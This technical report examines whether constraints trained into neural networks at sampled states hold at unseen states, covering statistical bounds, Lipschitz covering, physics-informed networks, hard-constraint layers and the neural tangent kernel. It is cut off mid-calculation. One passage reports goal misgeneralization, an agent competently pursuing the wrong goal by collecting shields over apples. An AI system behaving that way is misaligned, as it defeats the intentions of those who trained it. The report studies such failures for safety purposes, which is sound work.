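# Whether constraints trained into a neural network at sampled states hold at states it has not seen

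## What a behavioural constraint is, and which states count as unseen

A behavioural constraint on a neural network is a condition that the network's outputs should meet over a stated set of inputs. For example, a driving controller should keep the car away from pedestrians, and an image classifier should give a photograph the same label after someone rotates it. Engineers mostly impose such conditions by training the network on a finite number of inputs, but in use the network receives inputs that were not in training. Whether the condition still holds for these unseen inputs depends on which inputs are meant and what counts as holding.

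### Networks, losses and policies

A neural network is a function f_θ that turns one list of numbers, the input x, into another, the output f_θ(x). The subscript θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function, of which a large network has billions. To train a network, an engineer picks a loss: a single number that grows as the outputs on the training data get worse. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

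θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the list of those rates of change and α is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this step many times.

The loss is computed only on the training inputs, but the network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that corrects the output for one input also changes it for others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that two settings of the weights can therefore both score well on the training data but disagree on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favour some functions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

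In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. The network takes a state, meaning the agent's situation, as input and computes a policy π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. (This report calls any network's input a state, including images and prompts.) In cart-pole, a standard toy problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top upright. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page describes each state with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns 1 point per time step, and the episode ends early if the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) or the cart moves too far from the centre.

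### Four kinds of constraint

A pointwise equality is an equation that the outputs must satisfy at each state separately. For example, the two cart-pole probabilities must sum to one.

A pointwise inequality sets a bound at each state. Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cart-pole policy under such bounds. The policy should push left with probability at least 0.95 if the pole leans well to the left, and at most 0.05 if it leans well to the right. They imposed these bounds at 18 states, using nine cart positions with the pole leaning 0.25 radians to the left or right at each.

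Relational constraints tie together the outputs at two or more states, so that no state can satisfy or break one alone. "Same answer for the rotated image" is relational. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, write it as

‖f_θ(g(x)) − f_θ(x)‖² ≤ c

where g(x) is the altered input and c the discrepancy one is prepared to accept. Their other example of g changes the applicant's gender in a credit decision.

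Trajectory-level constraints apply to whole runs of states and actions. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches to each step a cost C(s, a), separate from the reward, and requires the expected total to stay below a limit d:

E[ Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

The discount factor γ, between zero and one, gives later steps less weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) used this form for a video game character that had to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time.

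*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that when a temperature limit is written as a constraint on expected cost, a process can overheat in individual episodes as long as the average cost over many episodes stays low. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts this kind of constraint with a hard rule, which must hold at every time step, and with a chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

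### Enforcing a constraint at samples, or building it in

The most direct way to train a constraint into a network is to label some states with the desired output and add them to the training data. For rotation invariance, this means adding rotated copies of each image with the original label, a practice called data augmentation.

Another way is a penalty. The engineer picks states s₁, …, s_n and adds to the loss a term that is positive only where the constraint fails:

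L_task(θ) + w · (1/n) Σ max(0, 0.95 − π_θ(left | s_i))

The weight w needs tuning because a value that is too low leaves the constraint poorly enforced, and one that is too high hurts performance on the task. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that training adjusts automatically, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it once the constraint holds by a margin. Boero and colleagues give every data point its own multiplier, so the weights grow largest at the points where the constraint is hardest to satisfy.

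In reinforcement learning, the penalty is often added to the reward, producing a shaped reward. This is a weak way to enforce a constraint by itself. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with a penalty of −100 for collisions may still collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if its estimate of future reward extrapolates poorly. Finding good penalty weights by hand is also hard. Roy and colleagues tried seven values per weight. With two constraints, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that obeyed both and still did the task well; with three constraints, none of the 343 did. Varga and colleagues instead calculated, before each update, the returns (reward totals) to attach to their 18 states so that the next gradient step would move the probabilities past the bounds. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far a training step at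 one state moves the output at another.

All of this is sampled enforcement, meaning that the constraint enters training only through a finite set of states. Boero and colleagues note that this makes the problem looser than the intended one. A network that satisfies a constraint everywhere also satisfies it at the samples, but one that satisfies it at the samples may violate it elsewhere. The sampled problem can therefore have solutions that reach a lower loss by breaking the constraint between samples.

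A built-in constraint avoids the difficulty, because the architecture satisfies it for every setting of the weights. Softmax is the familiar case. It is a final layer that takes raw outputs z₁, z₂, … and returns

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These numbers are positive and sum to one whatever the z's are, so the equality on the cart-pole probabilities holds at every state, including unseen ones. Softmax does not enforce the 0.95 bound, which still has to come from training or a more elaborate architecture. Augmentation gives no such guarantee. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* (Min and Azizan, 2024) reports that the outputs of networks trained that way often break the constraint slightly even on inputs like the training data, and that there is no assurance for inputs far from the data.

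### Three ways for a state to be unseen

If the cart is still at the centre of the track, a cart-pole state can be plotted as a point, with pole angle on the horizontal axis and angular velocity on the vertical axis. An engineer might sample 200 points at random from a rectangle on the left of the plot, where the pole leans left by 0.05 to 0.20 radians and is falling further left, and train the policy to push left with probability at least 0.95 at each point. Every other point on the plot is unseen.

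One kind of unseen state is a new draw from the same random procedure that produced the training states. If a network is trained on 200 sampled states, the 201st draw is unseen in this sense. The first 200 provide evidence about it, as a poll does about the next voter.

Someone looking for trouble could pick a point inside the rectangle because there are no sampled states nearby. The random procedure may rarely land there, so good results on fresh draws are weak evidence about that point. It would help to know that the policy changes slowly between sampled states. Varga and colleagues argue that if the policy is smooth, probabilities near the constrained points will be similar, and a finite grid of constraints is enough. The argument is reasonable but depends heavily on how smooth the policy is, since even a smooth policy can drift across the bound when the grid is coarse.

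The remaining kind of unseen state lies outside the region the data cover. A pole leaning 0.40 radians to the left, for example, is outside the rectangle, and neither the polling argument nor the smoothness argument applies far outside it.

In Varga and colleagues' experiment, the constrained states have the pole at 0.25 radians to the left or right. An episode ends at 0.2095 radians, so the agent never meets these states mid-episode. The nine states on each side differ only in cart position, so on a sheet of paper that omits cart position, all 18 fall on two points, one for each side. The agent acts only at pole angles between them.

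The picture also misleads when inputs have many dimensions. On paper, a point is inside the cloud of dots if it falls within a rubber band stretched around them. The mathematical version of the band is the convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about 100 numbers per input, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the sample has to exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d points before new ones land inside, which is about ten trillion for d = 100. They found the same with real photographs. Using 10 features from a trained image network, 92% of the test images in CIFAR, a standard collection of small pictures, fell within the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, none did. Image classifiers still do well on these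 test images, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes a state hard. For images and prompts, "outside the region the data cover" has to mean something else, such as far from every training example, or very improbable under the process that generated the examples.

### How often a constraint fails, and how badly

A constraint can hold exactly, within a tolerance, or on average. Tolerances are common even in architectures that build the constraint in. The network in *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025), for example, corrects its output repeatedly until the remaining error is below a chosen ε. Holding on average is a much weaker condition. Boero and colleagues observe that a constraint can hold on average but fail systematically in one region of the inputs, and that several constraints can each hold on average even when no region satisfies all of them.

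Let v(s) be the amount by which the constraint fails at state s, and zero where it holds. For the push-left bound, v(s) = max(0, 0.95 − π(left | s)). The violation rate is the probability that v(s) > 0 when s is drawn from a stated distribution, regardless of how large the violation is. The worst-case violation is the largest value of v(s) in a stated region, however unlikely the state where it occurs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues for a standard in between, robustness to most disturbances of an input, because training against the worst disturbance can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy.

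An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the pole leans left in 1,000 equally likely states. In 999 of them, the policy pushes left with probability 0.99. In the last one, only an immediate push to the left will catch the pole, and the policy pushes left with probability 0.02. The violation rate is 0.1%, and the average probability of pushing left is 0.989, which is above the bound. But the worst-case violation is 0.93, and an agent that reaches that state loses the pole 98 times in 100. A test on 500 random draws would miss the state about 61% of the time. If gusts of wind keep tipping the pole into that position, the violation rate over the states the agent actually meets climbs towards 100%, even though the network has not changed.

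A trained agent can fail rarely in random testing and still have failures that a targeted search finds quickly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet. It then fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing needed about that many to find one fall. A search guided by a second network, which had learned to predict failures from earlier versions of the agent that fell more often, found a fall after a median of 33 episodes.

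*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines two close counterparts for language models. Both use a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, so it is a violation rate. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n sampled queries. It tends to rise with n, and it is milder than a true worst case because it covers only the sampled queries. The paper puts the size of evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If one query in a million triggers a failure, a test of a thousand queries will almost certainly find no failures, although a billion queries will contain about a thousand.

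### Failed transfer and faithful transfer of a bad rule

A trained network may misbehave at a new state because the constraint did not carry over, or because it did carry over but was the wrong constraint. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction for goals. A flawed specification leads to specification gaming, whereas in goal misgeneralization the specification is correct but the network competently pursues a different goal once the situation changes.

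One of their examples is a grid world in which an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always about and shields are worth having. In 200-step episodes the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. The rewards were right throughout, but training had hardly visited a world without monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did visit one, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. (Failed transfer is the broader category, since Shah and colleagues reserve their term for competent behaviour and leave out networks that simply break down.)

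Varga and colleagues give the opposite case in a side experiment meant only to show that their method can constrain whole regions. They prescribed arbitrary actions inside four small discs on the plane of pole angle and angular velocity. In one disc, where the pole leans right and is falling further right, the rule was to push left with probability at least 0.95, the reverse of what their main experiment required. They report that training satisfied a constraint of this kind by the ninth episode, and that the result is a bad cart-pole policy. Counting violations would not reveal this fault, because the policy does what the rule requires. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that this fault and the shield-collecting agent's can occur in the same system. They need different repairs. More varied training states fixed the shield-collecting agent, whereas enforcing the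 disc rule at more states would only spread the wrong action over more of the plane.

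## What the samples guarantee by themselves

Suppose the rule is the right one and a trained network obeys it at every state someone has checked. Some conclusions about the other states, though fewer than one might hope, follow from this alone, without any theory of how gradient descent produced the weights.

### Fresh draws and training states

If a finished cart-pole policy breaks the push-left bound at a share p of all states, the chance that it shows no violations at 300 new states drawn at random is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is about 0.05. A policy with a violation rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test at most one time in twenty, so passing shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n draws without a violation put a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the rate, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million draws.

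The argument requires only independent draws, a test distribution that matches the one in use, and weights that are set before the first draw and not changed afterward. The network can be any size, and its output can vary by any amount between states.

Training states don't meet the requirement that the weights be fixed before the states are sampled, because gradient descent adjusted the weights to do well at those states. If the constraint is to push left, a policy that pushed left at its 300 training states and right everywhere else would have no violations at those states but an overall violation rate of practically 100%.

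Even a little selection among policies weakens the guarantee a test provides. If an engineer tests 1,000 policies that each break the rule at 1% of states, about 49 of them will pass a 300-state test by luck. To be 95% sure that none passes, the test needs about 985 states. Training selects from far more than 1,000 candidates. A small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^320,000 possible settings. By the same calculation, bounding its violation rate at 1% would take about 22 million training states.

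### Bounds for constrained learning

Counting settings is crude because many of them give nearly the same function. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) instead uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can sort into two groups in every possible way.

"Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning" calls a class of functions PACC learnable if a single procedure works for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, whatever the distributions of the data. Given enough samples, the procedure must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function that meets three conditions. Its expected loss is at most ε above the best that any function obeying the constraints could reach. It meets every average constraint to within ε. It also satisfies every pointwise constraint except on a set of states whose total probability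 is at most ε, so ε caps the violation rate for these constraints.

Their first theorem is that any class learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, provided the losses are bounded. The number of samples needed from each distribution is

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where C is a constant that they leave unspecified. If C were 1, a class with d = 10,000 would need about 100 million samples for ε = 1%.

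In the proof, each state scores 1 if the network satisfies the constraint there and 0 if it does not. With N this large, there is a probability of 1 − δ that, for every function in the class, the average score over the samples is within ε of the average over the whole distribution. This includes the trained network. If it satisfies the constraint at every sample, its average score over the samples is 1, so it satisfies the constraint at a new state drawn from the same distribution with probability at least 1 − ε.

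The bound on violations holds however the engineer found the network. The guarantee about the loss requires the lowest-loss network among those that obey the constraint at the samples, and gradient descent may not find it. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a second theorem for training with Lagrange multipliers. It assumes that the losses are convex in the network's output and change at a limited rate, that the network class comes within some distance ν of every function in a larger convex class, and that at least one network meets slightly tightened constraints by a margin. Under this theorem, the guarantee about the loss allows an extra loss proportional to ν, which more data does not remove, and the bound on violations stays the same.

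In their experiment on the Adult dataset, a small network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a constraint, reversing the recorded gender changed the prediction for around 8% of test samples. With a pointwise constraint on the change, the network became insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set. (They updated weights and multipliers in alternation, a shortcut that their convergence proof does not cover, so the test result is better evidence here than the theorem.)

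The worst violation can shrink slowly even as violations become rare. Boero and colleagues, including Chamon and Ribeiro, give an example with a single weight θ: minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for all states x between 0 and 1. The best θ that satisfies the constraint everywhere is 0. Training on N samples instead sets θ to the smallest sampled x, so the constraint fails at any state below that. A new state falls there with probability about 1/N, as the theory predicts. But the worst violation, at x = 0, equals θ, and it shrinks more slowly when states near zero are rarer. If x is uniform, a million samples bring θ down to about a millionth. If the chance of drawing a state below a small x is about e^(−1/x), a million samples leave θ near 0.07, and a billion leave it near 0.05.

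Boero and colleagues use the example to show that the loss, too, can approach its proper value arbitrarily slowly. They attribute this to states that strongly affect the best solution but rarely appear in a sample. The multipliers become very large at these states, so they cap them, which amounts to letting a few samples break the constraint. They tested this on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Compared with ordinary training, the capped version raised accuracy by 10.0% on the rarer of two sources of problems and lowered it by 0.7% on the more common one.

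None of these bounds extends to a distribution that supplied no samples. In Chamon and Ribeiro's experiment with small pictures of clothing, a network classified 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but none after an attack that altered each pixel by at most 0.04. They then ran a weaker version of the attack during training and also constrained the loss on the altered images, which made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Under a milder shift, where no state becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the violation rate can rise at most tenfold. But the old samples put no limit on the violation rate at states that training could never have drawn.

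### Covering the gaps

A statistical bound also leaves open where the violations lie. A geometric argument can rule out violations within a region, but it requires a limit on how quickly the network's output can change. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit, since moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. If the network satisfies a bound on its output with margin m at a sampled state, it also satisfies that bound at every state within m/L of the sample. If every state in the region is that close to some sample, the bound holds throughout the region, including at states chosen to try to violate it.

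With a margin of 0.05 and a constant of 2, each sample vouches for states up to 0.025 away. Measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, and let the region be a cube with sides of length 1. Each sample then covers a small cube of side 0.05, so a grid needs 20 points per axis:

| Inputs per state | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 4 (cart-pole) | 160,000 |
| 8 | 2.56 × 10¹⁰ |

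These figures are optimistic. The push-left rule requires a probability of at least 0.95, so the margin can be at most 0.05. A policy trained to a more realistic 0.97 has a margin of 0.02 and needs 50 points per axis, or 6.25 million samples for cart-pole. With ordinary straight-line distance, the eight-dimensional grid needs 57 points per axis instead of 20, or about 10¹⁴ in all. Random samples do worse than a grid because they clump and leave holes.

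For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the formula gives 20^784, a number with 1,021 digits. Real images fill only a tiny part of that cube. Covering that part might take far fewer samples, but someone has to describe it well enough to know that it is covered.

L is also hard to determine, because measuring how fast the output changes between neighbouring samples would miss a narrow spike between them. L has to be calculated from the weights instead. Simple bounds multiply together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and they tend to be far too large. In eight dimensions, doubling L multiplies the number of samples required by 256.

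### Whether training can reach an exact equality

An equality constraint cannot be satisfied with a margin. If a network's outputs should sum to one and do so at every sample, a Lipschitz constant limits how far the sum can move from one between samples, but cannot show that it stays at one. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint posted in July without peer review, makes the much stronger claim that, under its assumptions, a network that has to learn such an equality from samples will almost surely violate it at almost every input.

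The setting is a network that has more weights than training points and fits every training label exactly. Its activations (the fixed nonlinear functions inside each layer) must be real-analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. Tanh and GELU meet this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, doesn't because it has a corner at zero. The constraint has the form g(f_θ(x)) = 0, where f_θ(x) is the network's output at x and g is also analytic. For example, if the outputs must sum to one, g is their sum minus one.

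The proof uses the identity theorem. If a real-analytic function on a connected region is zero throughout any part of it that has positive volume, it is zero on the whole region. A function that is not zero everywhere can still be zero at some points, such as where it changes sign.

With the weights fixed, the constraint error g(f_θ(x)) is analytic in the input x, so either it is zero at every input or the set of inputs where it is zero has no volume. A network of this kind therefore cannot satisfy the equation in only half of the input space.

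At any fixed input x₀ outside the training set, the error is also analytic in the weights. It is not zero throughout M, the set of all weights that fit the training data, because a network with more weights than it needs can fit that data and still give a wrong answer at x₀. If M is connected, the theorem applies again, so the weights in M that satisfy the constraint at x₀ take up no volume within M, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. The weights that satisfy the constraint everywhere are a subset of these, so they take up no volume either.

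The result's premises exclude ReLU networks, because a piecewise-linear function can be flat in one place and sloped in another. They also require M to be connected, because if M came in separate pieces, every network in one piece might obey the constraint. The preprint acknowledges that the best-fitting weights form separate pieces for some datasets built in earlier work, and that nobody has fully explained when M is connected.

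The written proof also covers only networks with one output. The solutions of g(y) = 0 are then isolated numbers, and a continuous output cannot jump from one to another, so any network that obeys the constraint everywhere is constant. A constant network cannot fit two different training labels, so the theorem holds trivially when the labels differ. The cases that matter, such as several outputs with a fixed sum, depend on a short and seemingly correct remark that the proof carries over with more weights.

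The preprint does not establish that this geometric result carries over to gradient descent. It cites a result that, for almost every step size, a gradient step never carries a positive volume of starting weights into a set with no volume. From random initial weights, the chance of landing exactly on the constraint-obeying set after any finite number of steps is therefore zero. The preprint then extends this to the limit of training and calls the extension standard, but training can always converge to a set even if it has zero probability of being in that set at every finite step. M also has no volume in the space of all weights, because fitting m labels removes m dimensions, so the same reasoning would prove that training never converges to M, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

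The preprint borrows a technique developed for saddle points, which have a downhill direction that pushes nearby weights away. The constraint-obeying weights in M are minima like their neighbours, so nothing pushes training off them. It looks possible to replace the preprint's argument with a different one. Where the training labels impose independent conditions on the weights, as the preprint assumes, the squared loss curves upward in every direction leading off M. Gradient descent with small steps should then send different starting points to different parts of M, without concentrating them on a thin subset. This argument would still depend on the random start, because linearised training preserves some linear constraints exactly if the initial network already satisfies them.

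Even a repaired theorem would not cover most practical constraints. It concerns only exact satisfaction, so outputs that sum to 1.0000001 violate the constraint just as outputs that sum to 3 do. The preprint leaves open whether constraints can hold within a tolerance. The theorem also does not apply to inequalities. The weights that keep a probability above 0.95 by a small margin can fill a positive volume of weight space, so training can reach them. The preprint's conclusion still lists non-negative outputs among the properties that an architecture must build in, but non-negativity is an inequality, so the proof does not support this.

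### Equations obeyed only at the sampled points

Violations between samples can be very large. For example, a physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to solve a differential equation, and its loss includes the square of the residual (the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation) at a finite set of collocation points. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) show in *On the convergence of PINNs* that minimising this loss can lead to systematic overfitting, with networks whose derivatives grow without limit.

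A toy case shows the mechanism. Let the equation be u′(x) = 0 between 0 and 1, with u(0) = 0, so that the right answer is zero throughout. Check the equation at 101 points spaced 0.01 apart. A network with a single hidden unit can compute

u(x) = 5 + 5 · tanh(10,000 · (x − 0.505))

This function is practically zero up to x = 0.50 and practically 10 from x = 0.51 onwards, so the jump falls between two collocation points. The residual is below 10⁻³⁸ at all 101 collocation points but reaches 50,000 halfway up the jump. The answer is wrong by 10 on almost half the interval. Making the jump steeper brings the training loss closer to zero, while the average squared residual over the interval grows without limit.

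Doumèche and colleagues study functions that minimise the loss and do not specify which optimisation method finds them, so a given training run may well avoid such jumps. Practitioners do encounter the problem, though. *Physics-informed neural networks for form-finding of unilateral membrane structures* (2026) says it is well known that a network can fit the equation at a fixed set of points but not elsewhere.

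One remedy is ridge regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the toy case, with a penalty rate of one in a million, the weight of 10,000 alone would add 100 to the loss. The penalty in effect limits how steep the network can be, and this limit was missing from the covering argument. Doumèche and colleagues prove that if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the data grow, the error over the whole domain approaches the lowest attainable value, for both linear and nonlinear equations. A small average residual does not by itself guarantee that the network is close to the true solution. To guarantee that, they add a Sobolev penalty, which acts on the derivatives of the function, and their proof of this result is for linear equations.

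The other common remedy is to keep changing the collocation points. The membrane study draws new ones at regular intervals during training. In the toy case, the residual exceeds 1 only in a window about 0.0012 wide. A batch of 100 new random points has about a 12% chance of including one in that window, but the chance over fifty such batches is 99.8% if the jump stays where it is. Each new batch is also drawn independently of the current network, so the residual on it before the next update is a fair test of that network.

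*Adaptive Self-supervision Algorithms for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) reports that uniform resampling helps when there are many points but works poorly when there are few, especially if the solution has sharp local features. Later work often places more points where the residual is large, which *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) found improved predictions. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) draws the new points from a dense but fixed grid, so its method too would miss a jump that fits between two grid points.

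Resampling is relatively easy for networks that solve equations, because the engineer knows the equation and can compute its value at any point. It is much harder when a person must label every new state.

### Building the constraint in

The obvious reply is to stop relying on samples. In the toy case, writing the solution as u(x) = x · f_θ(x) makes u(0) = 0 hold for any weights. Min and Azizan do something similar for a much wider class of constraints with an architecture called HardNet, which adds a final layer that moves the network's output into the permitted set. For a single constraint a(x)·y ≤ b(x) on the output y, the layer computes

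P(f)(x) = f(x) − a(x) / ‖a(x)‖² · max(0, a(x)·f(x) − b(x))

If the output already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves the output to the nearest point on the boundary. In their example, the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1 the network returns (3, 5), and the layer corrects this to (4, 4).

With several constraints, the layer moves the output to the boundary of each violated constraint without changing the values of those already satisfied. Min and Azizan prove that the result meets every constraint at every input, including unseen states, for any weights. Training includes the added layer, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. They also prove that HardNet can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that obeys the constraints.

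The proof requires the constraints to be affine in the output (a weighted sum compared with a bound), although the weights and the bound can depend on the input in complicated ways. Every input must have at least one output that satisfies all the constraints. The constraints must also be independent of one another and no more numerous than the outputs. Even the push-left rule violates this last condition, because 0.95 ≤ π ≤ 1 puts two constraints on one number. A simpler method for that rule is to set π = 0.95 + 0.05 / (1 + e^(−z)), which stays in range for every z.

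Penalties often failed to enforce constraints in Min and Azizan's experiments. In one, networks had to learn a curve between −2 and 2 while avoiding forbidden zones, but their 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. A network trained with penalties entered the forbidden zones at about 205 of 401 test points, compared with 212 for a network with no constraint. HardNet never entered them, and its average squared error was 0.16, compared with 2.36 for the penalised network. In another experiment, networks had to solve optimisation problems with 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The penalised network met the inequalities to the two decimals reported, but on average it missed 49.98 of the 50 equations, typically by 0.17. This fits the pattern the unlearnability preprint predicts for equalities, even though these were ReLU networks, which its theorem does not cover.

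A built-in guarantee depends on the constraint being correct. To steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, Min and Azizan used a control barrier function, a function h(x) that stays at or above zero only in safe positions. Requiring h to fall no faster than a set rate keeps the vehicle safe, and this requirement is affine in the steering command. HardNet met the requirement throughout and scored 519 on the control objective, where lower is better. The penalised network scored 480 but violated the requirement. The requirement is calculated from the vehicle's known equations of motion, so if those are wrong, the layer will exactly enforce the wrong inequality.

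The method gets slower or weaker when the constraints are not affine. For other convex sets, Min and Azizan's layer must run an optimisation solver at every input. For curved equality constraints, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's network corrects its output repeatedly, each time projecting it onto a flat approximation of the curve. They point out that projecting onto a curved set, unlike projecting onto a flat one, can move a prediction further from a correct answer. Projection onto a curved set can therefore work against training.

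Other constraints do not fit this form. A projection layer handles one input at a time, so it cannot enforce a relational constraint such as "same answer for the rotated image", though equivariant architectures build in some symmetries by other means. A limit on average cost over an episode depends on states that the agent has yet to reach. For a rule such as refusing harmful requests, nobody has the formula that the layer would need. An engineer could train a classifier to recognise harmful requests and add a layer that forces a refusal whenever the classifier detects one. But the classifier learned from sampled requests, so whether it recognises a new one is again a question about unseen states.

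## What the neural tangent kernel predicts at other states

The guarantees so far assume that training could have returned any network that fits the samples. But for very wide networks trained by gradient descent, a formula gives the trained network's output at every state, including unseen ones. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) laid the groundwork for this formula, which can be used to calculate how far a constraint spreads from the states where an engineer imposed it.

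### From one training step to a formula

Take a network with one output. Let θ₀ be its initial weights and f_0(x) its initial output at state x. If the weights change only a little, the output changes almost in a straight line:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f_0(x) is the vector of rates at which the output at x changes with each weight. Linearised training treats this approximation as exact, so the output is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

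Now train on states x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N and the squared loss ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)². Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously:

dθ/dt = −η Σ_i ∇f_0(x_i) · (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

where t is training time and η the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by ∇f_0(x) gives the speed at which the output at any state x moves:

df_t(x)/dt = −η Σ_i K(x, x_i) · (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

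K(x, x′) = ∇f_0(x) · ∇f_0(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K, is large for two states when the same changes to the weights raise the output at both. Training on one state moves the output at another in proportion to the remaining error at the training state and to the value of K for the two states.

At the training states themselves, this equation involves only the errors, and its solution is that the list of errors at time t equals exp(−ηK(X, X)t) times the list at the start. Substituting that back and adding up the movement at x gives

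f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηK(X, X)t)) (Y − f_0(X))

The symbols are easiest to read from the right:

- X stands for the N training states and Y for their labels, so Y − f_0(X) lists the corrections that training has to make.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The bracket containing it gives the part of the corrections completed by time t. It is zero at the start and approaches I.
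- K(X, X) is the N × N table of similarities between training states. Its inverse allows for overlap, so that two nearly identical training states do not count twice.
- K(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each training state.

The formula requires K(X, X) to be invertible. For gradient descent with a finite step size η, (I − ηK(X, X))ᵗ replaces the exponential, where t is the number of steps.

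After long training the bracket becomes I, and the prediction simplifies to

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i w_i(x) · (y_i − f_0(x_i)), with w(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹

The numbers w_i(x), called kernel weights below, depend on where the states are and not on the labels.

### When wide networks follow the formula

The straight-line approximation stays accurate because the network is wide. Suppose a layer has n hidden units, each weight starts at a size of about 1, and the network multiplies each unit's contribution to the output by 1/√n. Moving every outgoing weight by about 1/√n in the right direction is enough to raise the output by 1, because n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01. Because the weights barely change, the gradients that depend on them barely change either, and so the kernel stays nearly the same.

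Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel of a randomly initialised network approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel doesn't change during training. Those three properties therefore determine which states the network treats as similar, and neither the data nor the constraint can change this.

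*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that if every hidden layer has n units, the network's output stays within order 1/√n of the linearised network's output throughout training. The theorem assumes squared loss, inputs of norm at most 1, a learning rate below a threshold, and a limiting kernel whose smallest eigenvalue on the training data is above zero. As stated, it applies to each input separately, with high probability over the random initialisation, so it is better suited to predicting the output at a given state than to bounding the worst violation in a region.

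In the same paper, Lee and colleagues tested the formula at unseen states. They trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples and tracked the outputs at points on the straight line between two training inputs from different classes. The average output and the spread across the 100 networks followed the theory closely throughout training. A wide convolutional network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images also stayed close to its linearised version.

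The match has limits even in these experiments. The gap shrank as networks got wider but grew with the size of the dataset. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target, and the gap can become much larger late in training. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime.

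Neural tangent kernel analysis also applies to constraints on derivatives. *When and Why PINNs Fail to Train* (Wang and Yu, 2020) derives the kernel for physics-informed networks and proves that, under suitable conditions, it too stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit.

### How far a correction carries

Suppose a network's output starts at zero everywhere, every state has a kernel similarity of 1 with itself, and the constraint is f ≥ 0.9. An engineer picks two constrained states, whose similarity to each other is 0.5, and trains the output at both to 1. (The numbers are invented, but they form a valid kernel.) Then

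K(X, X) = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] and K(X, X)⁻¹ Y = (2/3, 2/3)

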